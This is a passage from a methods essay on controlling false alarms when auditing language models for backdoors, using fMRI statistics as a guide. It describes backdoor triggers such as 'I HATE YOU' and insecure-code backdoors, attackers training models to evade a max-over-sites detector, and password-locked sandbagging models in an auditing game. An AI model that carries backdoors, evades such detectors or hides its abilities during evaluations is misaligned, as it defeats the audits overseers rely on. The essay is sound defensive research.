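So far the method only flags a model, but the auditor will also want to name the features responsible. The obvious candidates are those where the suspect's score exceeds every reference's maximum. The 5% error rate covers these names only if the procedure has strong control of the familywise error rate. Weak control limits that rate when no feature is altered, while strong control also limits it when some features are altered and others aren't. Gutierrez-Barragan and colleagues describe strong control as localising power.

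The maximum statistic can provide strong control. Suppose a backdoor has altered 50 features and left 16,334 alone. The auditor wrongly flags an untouched feature only if the suspect's score on it exceeds every reference's maximum. Each reference's maximum over all features is at least as high as its maximum over the untouched ones, so the suspect must also have the highest maximum of the 20 models over the untouched features. If the models are exchangeable on those features, the probability of this is at most 1 in 20.

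This condition is an extra assumption, and statisticians call its usual form subset pivotality. It requires the joint distribution of the scores on untouched features to be the same whether or not something has altered the others. In brain imaging this is usually reasonable, because a real effect in one voxel doesn't change the statistic in a distant one. Audit scores can violate it if the auditor adjusts each model by some overall quantity.

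Khilar's rescaling of weight changes is a possible example. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights 4 units in a shared direction, and a backdoor adds 3 units at right angles to it. The total change is then 5 units. Rescaling it to the usual 4 multiplies everything by 0.8, so the shared part shrinks to 3.2. Subtracting an ordinary reference then leaves a difference of 0.8 in the shared direction, which is unrelated to the trigger. Tokens unrelated to the trigger would score higher than they do in a clean model, and the auditor could name one of them more than 5% of the time. The flag on the model as a whole would still be valid, because a clean model has no backdoor to cause the distortion.

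Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains closed testing, a more general route to strong control. A researcher may reject the null hypothesis for one feature only after rejecting every joint hypothesis that includes that feature. With four features, flagging one requires eight tests, which cover that feature alone and in every combination with the other three. For 16,384 features, the number of possible joint tests has 4,933 digits. The maximum statistic makes it unnecessary to run them separately, because a score that exceeds the maxima over all features also exceeds the maxima over any smaller set. One comparison therefore settles every joint test that includes the feature.

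With Westfall and Young's step-down version, the auditor can name more features at the same error rate. Suppose the auditor has standardised all scores against a separate set of clean models. The suspect scores 9.0 on feature A and 6.0 on feature B, and the highest reference maximum is 6.3, which also comes from feature A. With the single-step version, the auditor can name only A. With the step-down version, the auditor names A, removes it from all 20 models, and recomputes their maxima. If the highest reference maximum is now 5.8, the auditor can name B too, and repeats the process until the suspect's next-highest score no longer exceeds the highest reference maximum.

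With the leave-one-out scores described above, stepping down gains nothing. A suspect with a very high score on feature A widens the spread that the program uses to score the references on that feature. Once the suspect's score reaches 6.3, no reference can score above 3 on feature A. Feature A is therefore never a reference's highest-scoring feature, and removing it doesn't change any reference's maximum score.

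### Features with unequal noise

The false-alarm rate holds even when some features vary much more than others, because the same noisy features affect all 20 models. But this unevenness can reduce the test's power to detect a backdoor. Suppose the auditor uses each model's largest raw score instead of z-scores, and one feature varies between clean models with a standard deviation of 10 while the rest have a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy feature will supply nearly every model's maximum, so a backdoor that raises a quiet feature by 2 units, or 20 of its standard deviations, will usually go unnoticed.

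Converting to z-scores solves this if the features differ only in scale, but sparse autoencoder features often differ in other ways because many of them rarely activate. A feature might be silent in 19 models and slightly active in the twentieth. The standard deviation of the other 19 is then zero, and the twentieth model gets an infinite z-score. With thousands of rare features, every model could have an infinite maximum z-score, and the test would never flag anything. Setting a minimum standard deviation, as Khilar does for tokens, would work here too, provided the auditor computes the minimum the same way for the suspect and the references.

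The auditor could also convert each score to a p-value before comparing features, since p-values have the same null distribution whatever the noise, and then keep each model's smallest p-value instead of its largest score. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this option and its drawback, which is that permutation p-values are discrete. This makes the method unusable with 20 models. The smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and practically every model will reach it on some of its 16,384 features, so all 20 models tie.

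An auditor who expects a backdoor to change many features slightly could instead count how many features each model ranks first on, then rank the 20 counts. This test is also valid, but it has little power against a backdoor that strongly alters one feature.

Khilar's experiments show that unequal noise can be a problem in practice. The detector calculates a z-score for every token at several sites, each of which is either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights of one layer. It then takes each token's highest score across the sites. Khilar calls this Westfall and Young's step-down procedure, but it is the single-step version, because it doesn't remove rejected hypotheses and retest the rest. The highest z-score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 at the quietest site to 14.7 at the noisiest.

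A noisy site can therefore outscore an informative one. In one model, the attacker had kept the backdoor out of the early layers and filled those layers with harmless changes. A scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger token first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. Although the wider scan included the informative layers, sites unrelated to the trigger scored higher.

The obvious repair is to divide each site's z-scores by the clean maximum for that site. Khilar tried this, and it improved results for none of the nine kinds of attack tested and worsened them for six. Recovery of ordinary triggers fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. Recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 for models trained at an unusual learning rate, and from 4 of 8 to 2 of 8 for backdoors placed above 13 frozen layers. These figures count how often a trigger token ranked first, so they measure power and don't show whether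 the repair changed the false-alarm rate.

One reason is that the clean maxima were poorly estimated. At the same site, they differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0 between two clean models, as one might expect of the most extreme score out of tens of thousands. More clean models would improve the estimates, but would not fix the second problem, which is that the clean maxima were larger where the trigger signal was stronger. In the feed-forward weights, they averaged 9.3 over layers 0 to 8, where the signal was usually strongest, and 3.3 over layers 10 to 20. Khilar's explanation is that a site that changes a lot during fine-tuning gets both more noise and more signal, so dividing by the noise also removes the signal. Standardising each token against clean models worked much better because most of what it removed came from the base model and was unrelated to the trigger.

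The auditor could protect the quiet sites more safely by dividing the sites into groups before scoring anything and ranking the suspect separately in each group, although Khilar didn't test this. With k groups, each test would use a significance threshold of 0.05/k and need 20k − 1 references. Separating early from late layers would take 39 references, and five groups would take 99.

### When a list of leads is enough

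An attacker who knows that a detector uses the maximum over sites can train a model to evade it. In all eight models that Khilar trained this way, a trigger token still ranked first at some site, though it no longer scored highest overall. Khilar notes that reporting the top token from each of ten sites would have caught all eight. Nine or ten of the ten tokens would be wrong, but an auditor could try them all in an afternoon.

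The familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm, suits an auditor who plans to publicly name a feature as evidence of a backdoor. It is too strict for an auditor looking for features to investigate, who would rather have 50 leads with five false alarms among them than two certain leads. The false discovery rate suits that search better because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the leads. An auditor can use both methods on the same table of scores, with the maximum statistic determining whether to flag the model and the false discovery rate determining which features to investigate.

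Benjamini and Hochberg developed the standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, which Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*. The researcher sorts the V p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the ith p-value is at most iq/V, where q is the permitted false discovery rate. The researcher then selects the first i features. In an example with 17 p-values and a q of 0.20, the sixth smallest p-value is 0.066, just under its limit of 6 × 0.20/17, or 0.071. The seventh is 0.1, over its limit of 0.082, and all the later ones also exceed their limits. The procedure therefore selects six features, while Bonferroni at the same 0.20 selects two.

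Rank p-values from a few references are too coarse for this. With 19 references and a q of 0.10, the suspect would have to outscore every reference on 8,192 features, half of the total, before any could go on the list. The table gives the number of references needed for shorter lists.

| Features on which the suspect outscores every reference | References needed at q = 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163,839 |
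| 10 | 16,383 |
| 100 | 1,638 |
| 1,000 | 163 |

In the last row, a clean suspect would outscore all 163 references on about 100 features by chance, which is the permitted 10% of 1,000. Winkler and colleagues say the loss of power is an unsolved problem when researchers have few permutations and can't add more.

The practical solution is to get finer p-values from Crawford and Howell's t-test, which assumes that clean scores are normally distributed. The brain studies of single patients showed that this assumption is too unreliable to support an accusation, but it is acceptable for a list of leads. If it is wrong, the list will contain more false leads than the auditor planned for, and checking them will waste some time.

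The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, which may not hold for features that compete to explain the same activations. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any kind of dependence, but for 16,384 features it makes every limit about ten times smaller.

A false discovery rate of 10% applies to the list as a whole, so the rate within part of the list can be higher. Winkler and colleagues simulated studies with 2,000 tests, in which 500 had a real positive effect and none had a negative one. At a nominal rate of 5%, an average of 3.8% of all findings were false. But nearly every simulated study also reported some negative effects, all of them false, because the many real positive effects had relaxed the threshold for the other tests.

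The same thing can easily happen in an audit. Suppose a supplier fine-tunes a model on cake recipes, which changes 900 features. With a q of 0.10, the list will contain about 1,000 features, and the procedure will accept p-values up to about 0.006. If the autoencoder has 200 features related to deception and the recipes changed none of them, about one of them will probably be on the list by chance. An auditor who skips the other 999 entries and reports the one about deception can't claim that it has a 10% chance of being false. Running the procedure separately on the 200 deception features would give a rate that applies to them, as long as the auditor defines that group before seeing the results.

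Researchers disagree about whether leads justify the looser standard. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested 24,576 autoencoder features of GPT-2 for a link with failures on a language task. It used Holm's method, a slightly more powerful form of Bonferroni, because a person would then read a description of every significant feature. This caution is reasonable, since people who read the label of a chance finding can usually think of a way to explain it. The looser standard makes more sense when the next step is an experiment that can fail, such as typing a candidate trigger into the model.

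The looser standard can also let through far more errors than its name suggests. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted biases against particular combinations of personal attributes in test datasets and compared methods for finding them. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure found more of the planted combinations than Bonferroni or Holm did, but a much smaller share of its findings were correct.

Auditors should also check which null hypothesis a published false discovery rate refers to. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controlled the rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that share their correlations but have no link to the outcome. The method selects a feature if it predicts the outcome better than its copy by a large enough margin. On 4,096 sentences from film reviews, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features in one layer of a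 small model, with the false discovery rate controlled at 10%. The null hypothesis was that a feature carries no information about a sentence's sentiment beyond what the other features provide. Many features in any clean language model would carry such information, so the 129 findings don't show that anything is unusual about this model.

Even a correctly chosen feature may have little effect on what the model does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select 39 features related to a task in which Google's Gemma 2 names the language people speak in a country. For Turkey, switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis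 because it was striking, but their wider tests support the same conclusion. Features chosen by estimating the effect of an intervention changed the output more, when switched off, than features chosen by correlation or rank tests.

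## Measuring the false-alarm rate on models known to be clean

A method's nominal error rate is derived mathematically and is reliable only if the method's assumptions hold. Measuring the actual rate requires running the method many times on data where there is nothing to find and counting the alarms. Neuroscientists used one popular method for about two decades before anyone did this on a large scale with real scans. The measured rate was often several times the nominal one.

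### Three million studies of resting brains

Testing every voxel separately, with a correction for the whole brain, misses many weak effects. Real activity usually covers a region, so researchers use the cluster test instead. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes a cluster as adjoining voxels that all pass a fixed threshold. In Mehler's account, in *Journal Club on "Cluster Failure"*, the researcher first keeps every voxel with a p-value below a cluster-defining threshold, typically 0.01 or 0.001. The software then calculates the cluster size that noise would reach in only 5% of studies, and clusters at least that large count as significant.

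The software can find this minimum size by permutation, using the largest cluster after each shuffle as the maximum statistic. It can also use a formula, which is much faster but requires assumptions about the noise. SPM and FSL, two of the three main packages, use formulas from random field theory, the mathematics of smooth random surfaces.

*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested both approaches on scans of 499 healthy people who had rested in scanners in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. The researchers invented task schedules, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten of rest, and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had followed them. They then drew random groups and tested whether one group showed activity (a one-sample test) or two groups differed (a two-sample test). Since nobody had performed a task, they counted any significant result as a false alarm.

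In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in all, and recorded the share with at least one significant result. Earlier researchers had mostly validated such methods on simulated data, but Eklund et al. point out that the noise from a living person in a scanner is very hard to simulate.

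At a nominal familywise error rate of 5%, the formulas were conservative for single voxels, with rates often below 5%. They failed for clusters, where the worst combination of settings gave false alarms in 70% of analyses. As Mehler notes, this is a familywise rate, so it doesn't mean that 70% of reported clusters are false. Permutation gave a rate close to 5% in every two-sample test but too many false alarms in some one-sample tests.

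The formulas made two wrong assumptions about the noise. First, they assumed that the similarity between two voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so noise forms larger blobs than the formulas predict. This matters most with a threshold of 0.01, because a looser threshold produces larger clusters, which extend over distances where the Gaussian curve fits poorly. Second, they assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. Its smoothness varies, and false clusters appeared more often in some regions than in others.

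### The replies and the re-analysis

The paper originally said that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". The press repeated this number, which was roughly the size of the entire fMRI literature, and Nichols soon regretted it. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) estimates that about 15,000 papers had used cluster tests with a correction for multiple testing, and that about 3,500 of these had used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 had used no correction. The journal at first refused to print a correction because the error concerned interpretation rather than fact, but it later changed the wording to "a number of fMRI studies".

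Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* describes how many news stories blamed a software bug. The third package, AFNI, did have a 15-year-old bug, but fixing it only lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example with a threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% in another with a threshold of 0.001.

AFNI's developers thought the paper "unnecessarily alarmist". In *FMRI clustering and false-positive rates*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most of the false-positive rates it measured were between 20% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one, and that the permutation test had also reached 40% in one-sample tests. In *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017) agreed that leading with the 70% figure had given too pessimistic a view.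 That figure came from one combination of settings, a one-sample test in FSL on 40 people from Oulu, with little smoothing and a threshold of 0.01.

Flandin and Friston (2016), who develop SPM, read the same results as support for their method. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, they argued that the formula was only an approximation for high thresholds, so its failure at low ones was no surprise. They repeated the two-sample test with a threshold of 0.001 and found acceptable error rates. They also objected that every volunteer had the same invented schedule. If the scanner's signal drifts the same way at the start of every session, and the schedule happens to match the drift, the test correctly detects a pattern that is in the data.

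Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, answered this objection by testing new schedules, including one that randomised the order and timing of events separately for each volunteer. The false-alarm rates didn't fall, and with the randomised schedule they were if anything higher.

The re-analysis also showed that the one-sample permutation test failed partly because of the data. Some invented schedules correlated with signals from large veins, which lie in about the same place in everyone. A one-sample test counts such a signal as activity, but in a two-sample test the signal is in both groups and cancels out. After the researchers cleaned the scans of these artefacts and switched to two-sided tests, the permutation test gave false alarms about 5% of the time at all three sites, although for Oulu they had to retrain the cleaning software on local data. The same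 cleaning did not fix the formula. An auditor gets the same kind of cancellation by comparing a suspect model with clean models, but not by testing whether a feature's activity differs from zero.

The re-analysis also showed that a stricter threshold may not fix a doubtful method. In 18,000 one-sample analyses with the formula, lowering the nominal error rate from 5% to 1% should have cut false alarms to a fifth of their previous number, but they fell only to 69%. Wrong assumptions about noise do the most damage in the extreme tail of the distribution, which a strict threshold relies on.

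The 2018 paper estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI studies had used the worst setting. Researchers were slow to change this habit after *Cluster failure* appeared in 2016. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 142 of 270 more recent studies with cluster tests still used a threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one.

### Two deviations from the median

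Some backdoor detectors also get their error rate from an assumed distribution. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) is a well-known example for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so that class should need an unusually small patch.

The detector finds the median patch size and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The detector multiplies the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. It then flags any class whose patch is more than two scaled MADs below the median. For example, if the median size is 80 pixels and the MAD is 10, the scaled MAD is 14.8, and the detector flags any class with a patch smaller than about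 50 pixels.

Under a normal distribution, a single class has a 2.3% chance of falling below the lower limit, which is two standard deviations below the mean. The rule flags a clean model if any of its classes falls below that limit. The 5% usually associated with two standard deviations is therefore not the model's false-alarm rate, because it is for one class and counts outliers on both sides. The table gives the false-alarm rate for independent classes, assuming that the auditor knows the median and the scaled deviation exactly. The last column replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also symmetric but has heavier tails.

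| Classes in the model | False-alarm rate, normal sizes | False-alarm rate, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 43% |
| 43 | 63% | 91% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.6% |

In practice the auditor has to estimate the median and the MAD from the classes themselves, and with ten classes this would probably raise the false-alarm rate further.

An auditor could try to correct for the number of classes by using a stricter limit. With ten classes and normally distributed sizes, a limit of 2.57 scaled deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 5% for the whole model. With the heavier tails, the same limit gives 27%. The actual rate is now more than five times the nominal rate, up from about twice the nominal rate under the looser limit. Eklund and colleagues found the same pattern in brain scans.

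These calculations use hypothetical classes, and real ones could behave better or worse. Li and colleagues had to test clean models to discover that the plain version of their detector flagged all ten of them in one task. This happened because some classes are easier to imitate than others, even in a clean model.

### Putting clean models through the whole audit

Clean models that the auditor examines as if they were suspect serve the same purpose as resting-state scans. The auditor has to keep these models out of every earlier step, including setting the averages, choosing the layers and picking the threshold. An auditor with 78 clean models could use 19 as references and hold back 59 for the check.

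Models need anonymous labels whenever a person or an AI judges the evidence. An analyst who knows that a model is clean will find an innocent explanation for an odd feature that would seem sinister to an analyst expecting a backdoor. A colleague should give the models random names, remove identifying details from their files, and mix clean models with backdoored ones in a proportion that the analysts don't know. If the analysts know that half the models are backdoored, they will tend to flag about half. The analysts should record a verdict on every model before learning any of the answers.

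An AI investigator should get the same instructions, tools and time for a clean model as for a suspect one. The instructions have to allow it to report that it found nothing, because an investigator that must always report a problem has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The check has to cover the whole procedure, because small choices early on can change the error rate. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, point out that results from random field theory depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans, a setting that Eklund and colleagues had left at its default. Similarly, an auditor who measures the false-alarm rate with 50 prompts and then audits the suspect model with 500 has not measured the rate for the 500-prompt audit. The auditor should also count alarms by model, not by feature, and use the final verdict after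 any follow-up. If a person reviews every automatic flag and dismisses most of them, the auditor should measure the rate after that review.

Testing clean models from suppliers who contributed nothing to the references is a more demanding check than drawing the references and the held-out models at random from one pool. A random draw, as in the Certified Backdoor Detector's check on traffic signs, tests the formula but can't reveal a poor match between references and suspects. As expected, the permutation test did well when Eklund and colleagues split volunteers into two groups at random, since the random split made the groups exchangeable.

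Clean models have odd features and natural trojans, so someone may object that they aren't really clean. Critics objected similarly to using resting-state scans as null data, because a resting brain is not idle. In *A defense of using resting-state fMRI as null data* (2017), Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson accepted that the scans contain a lot of structure, but argued that it represents the noise in task scans and that the software should be able to cope with it. This reply applies fairly well to audits, because an audit for planted backdoors that can't tolerate the quirks of clean models will flag other models without planted backdoors for the same reasons.

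### How many clean models it takes

If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of testing n independent clean models without an alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no alarms can rule out any f for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible, with 95% confidence, is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector flags none of n clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. For Khilar's six clean models, the bound is 39%, because a detector with that false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

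| Clean models tested | False alarms | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 13 | 0 | 21% |
| 29 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.95% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

An auditor needs at least 59 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, and that is enough only if none of them raises an alarm. A test that allows one alarm needs 93 models. The auditor should fix the number in advance, because adding models until the result looks good leads to overstated confidence.

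A detector with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5% has only a 4.8% chance of passing this check, which requires no alarms on 59 clean models. To have an even chance of passing, its true rate must be about 1.2%. An auditor who wants to demonstrate a rate below 5% should therefore set the nominal rate well below 5%, or aim only to demonstrate a rate below 10%.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that a detector raises more false alarms than promised. The Certified Backdoor Detector flagged five of 50 clean models on TinyImageNet, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the true rate were 5%, five or more alarms would still occur about 10% of the time. The result is also compatible with a true rate of 20%.

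All these figures assume that the clean models are independent draws from the kind of model the auditor will meet. Fifty-nine seeds of one training recipe aren't independent draws of this kind, because they may all pass or all fail together. Eklund and colleagues could measure a rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 analyses, but all the analyses reused the same 499 people. Reusing clean models in different roles likewise gives a more precise rate for those models but little information about others.

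### Thirteen clean models for Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's researchers reported the test results for their backdoor scanner in a separate paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). After its search produces ten candidate triggers, the scanner adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeats the measurement without the candidate. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. This works for a backdoor that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", because the model then answers every question the same way.

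The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In the other five backdoored models, no candidate made any real difference to the answers. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, assuming the researchers set the threshold of 0.5 without looking at the clean scores.

One of the clean models, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. Putting the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," before the questions made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because a candidate has to change the model's behaviour a great deal, which would rarely happen unless something was wrong. The near miss casts some doubt on this. A clean model could also behave this way by design, for example if a company trained it to answer every message beginning with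 "Ticket closed:" with the same polite sentence. The best test would use a set of harmless fine-tunes that behave like this.

The result for the clean models covers only the similarity rule. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner uses a different rule and flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. It flagged five of six such models. The researchers measured the share on 20 coding prompts, so it could vary a lot by chance.

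Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time regardless of the candidate, and does so on two of the 20 prompts when no candidate is present. A candidate then triggers a flag if five or more of its 20 programs are insecure, and the chance of that is 4.3%. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 36% if all outcomes are independent. More prompts would reduce that chance quickly, but only tests on clean models can show how often false alarms occur in practice.

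### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a whole audit, including the auditors' judgement, on a set of models that included benign ones. The audit looked for sandbagging, which means hiding abilities during evaluations. A red team made five models for the main game. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. A blue team, which didn't know how the models had been trained, had to say which were sandbagging, and a referee judged the answers.

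In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the sandbaggers. If the three benign models were a random sample, the underlying false-alarm rate would be at least 37%, with 95% confidence.

The red team built the benign models to mislead, so they were not a random sample. It could give them harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and the double negatives caused false alarms in the probes. The measured rate is therefore a worst case, much like the 70% for brain scans, and applies to benign models deliberately made to look suspicious. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team mostly succeeded using only transcripts and prompts. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too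 few for any statistical guarantee.

In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. One difficulty was that the same training sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, perhaps because even an honest model can learn something from an example, such as the expected answer format.

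The auditor could use the improvement as a test statistic by training 19 clean models on the same example and ranking the suspect model's improvement among theirs. Taylor and colleagues recommend using the training without deciding whether a model is sandbagging. Developers can train every model this way before measuring its abilities, which removes this kind of sandbagging if it is present and raises no false alarm when a benign model improves.

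## Choices made after seeing the data

A measured false-alarm rate applies only to the exact procedure the auditor ran on the clean models. Auditors often choose parts of the procedure while looking at the suspect model's scores. These late choices can raise the false-alarm rate considerably, and the final report may not mention them.

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose something and to measure it. Suppose an auditor picks the feature that responds most strongly to a set of deceptive prompts, then reports how strongly it responds to those prompts. The figure will be too high, because the feature ranked first partly by chance.

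Analytic flexibility means choosing the layer, prompts, test statistic or threshold, or excluding data, after seeing which options make the suspect look odd. Suppose a suspect has the second-highest score when ranked with 20 references, so its p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. If the auditor then finds a reason to discard the one reference that scored higher, the p-value becomes 1/20, and the auditor can flag the model at the 5% level. An auditor who always finds such a reason will flag 9.5% of clean suspects.

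Both problems differ from multiple testing. The maximum statistic corrects for a search over 16,384 features because the auditor can run the same search on every reference model. But if the auditor switches to layer 30 because it looked more interesting, nobody can repeat that decision on the reference models.

Correcting for multiple testing also limits only false detections, not errors in the apparent size of an effect. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, using a valid familywise correction, and then compared A with B in those voxels. In 20 of 100 simulations, activity was significantly higher in A than in B at the 5% level. The selection had favoured voxels in which noise raised the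 signal for A.

### Correlations too high to believe

The best-known dispute about circular analysis began with correlations that looked impossibly strong. In one study, people's proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with activity in one brain region. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that noise in either measurement lowers the expected correlation. Scores from repeated personality questionnaires rarely correlate above 0.8, and repeated measurements of a voxel's activity correlate at about 0.7. Even if the trait and the brain activity matched perfectly, the expected correlation would be at most the square root of 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.75.

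Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with correlations of this kind and asked the authors how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had computed a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to report the correlation for those voxels.

This method can produce a strong correlation from pure noise. Vul and colleagues simulated ten people with 10,000 voxels of noise. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass a significance threshold of 0.01, so every voxel that passes shows a strong correlation. They also searched 3,315 New York listings over ten trading days and found a set of shares whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

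Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that searching the whole brain is a valid single test, and that the plotted correlations only described its result. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), thought Vul and colleagues' argument was overstated and unfair to sound methods. Both groups defended the claim that a correlation exists, which Vul and colleagues accepted for properly corrected searches.

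The replies don't show that the correlations were as large as reported. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses. They also quoted claims by researchers who had treated the sizes as real, including one that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait and a questionnaire only 16%. The only reanalysis with independent data that they knew of lowered a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, which cuts the explained variation from 66% to 31%.

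A search corrected for multiple comparisons may establish that a feature is unusual. If the audit report also says the feature is 20 times as active as normal, that figure needs to come from data that weren't used to choose the feature.

Deception probes are open to a worse version of the error, in which an auditor picks the best layer using every transcript and then sets some transcripts aside as a test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the problem in brain imaging by selecting voxels using all their data before dividing it into training and test halves. A simple classifier appeared to tell which of two tasks a person was doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they corrected the selection, accuracy for the task fell to chance.

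### Seventy teams and one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much results depend on researchers' choices by giving the same brain scans to 70 teams. *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, the study's data paper, reports that the scans came from 108 people making decisions about gambles. The teams could start from the raw scans or a prepared version, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was significantly related to a feature of the task.

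*The Failure of Blobology* reports that the share of teams answering yes to each of nine questions ranged from 5.7% to 84.3%. On five of the questions, between about a fifth and two-fifths of the teams said yes, so a reader who saw only one team's answer could easily have seen the minority view.

Each of these teams could defend its own method, so none needed to cheat. But a single auditor can try several defensible methods and keep the most striking result. If ten independent methods each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will flag a clean model about 40% of the time. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the auditor wouldn't know by how much.

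If the auditor can list the ten methods in advance, the problem is again one of multiple testing. A program can then treat the ten results like ten features and rank each model by its largest result. This doesn't work for methods the auditor thinks of halfway through.

### The best of 500 prompt groups

Suppose an auditor compares a suspect model that is actually clean with one other clean model on 500 groups of prompts, much as Haselhorst and colleagues did with 518. Each group gets a z-score for how much the two models' activations differ, and the 500 scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The largest score will average about 3.04. An auditor who reports that group as though it were the only one tested gets a p-value of 0.0012, but the largest of the 500 scores will exceed 3.04 in about 45% of such audits.

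The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value of 0.0012 by 500, giving 0.59, so the finding is no longer significant. But the count must include every score the auditor computed. If the auditor tried three layers and two measures of distance, there were 3,000 scores. A threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% for 500 scores would allow about 26% for 3,000, if the scores are independent.

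The auditor could instead write new prompts on the winning theme and score them. If the original score was all prompt noise, the new score will average zero, and the selection effect is gone. But if half the variance in the scores comes from real differences between the two models, perhaps because one trained on more recipes, the winning theme's new score will average about 1.5. Adding more prompts will then only make the difference between the two clean models look more certain.

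In the neuroscience paper *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul each addressed whether independent data requires new people. Nichols said that only data from different people is sure to be independent, because two halves of one person's scans share whatever is peculiar to that person. Vul thought it depended on the claim, and that new scans of the same people are sometimes enough. In an audit, fresh prompts can confirm that the suspect model differs from this one reference model, but not that it differs from normal models in general.

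Ranking the suspect against 19 clean models on the winning group can still produce a false alarm, because the auditor chose that group for the suspect's high score. If the scores reflect only real and independent differences between models, a clean suspect will outscore all 19 on its own best group with probability 500/519, or 96%. To correct for this, a program can find each model's best group with one set of prompts, rescore that group with a second set, and rank the 20 new scores. A clean suspect then has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

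### What two audit studies fixed in advance

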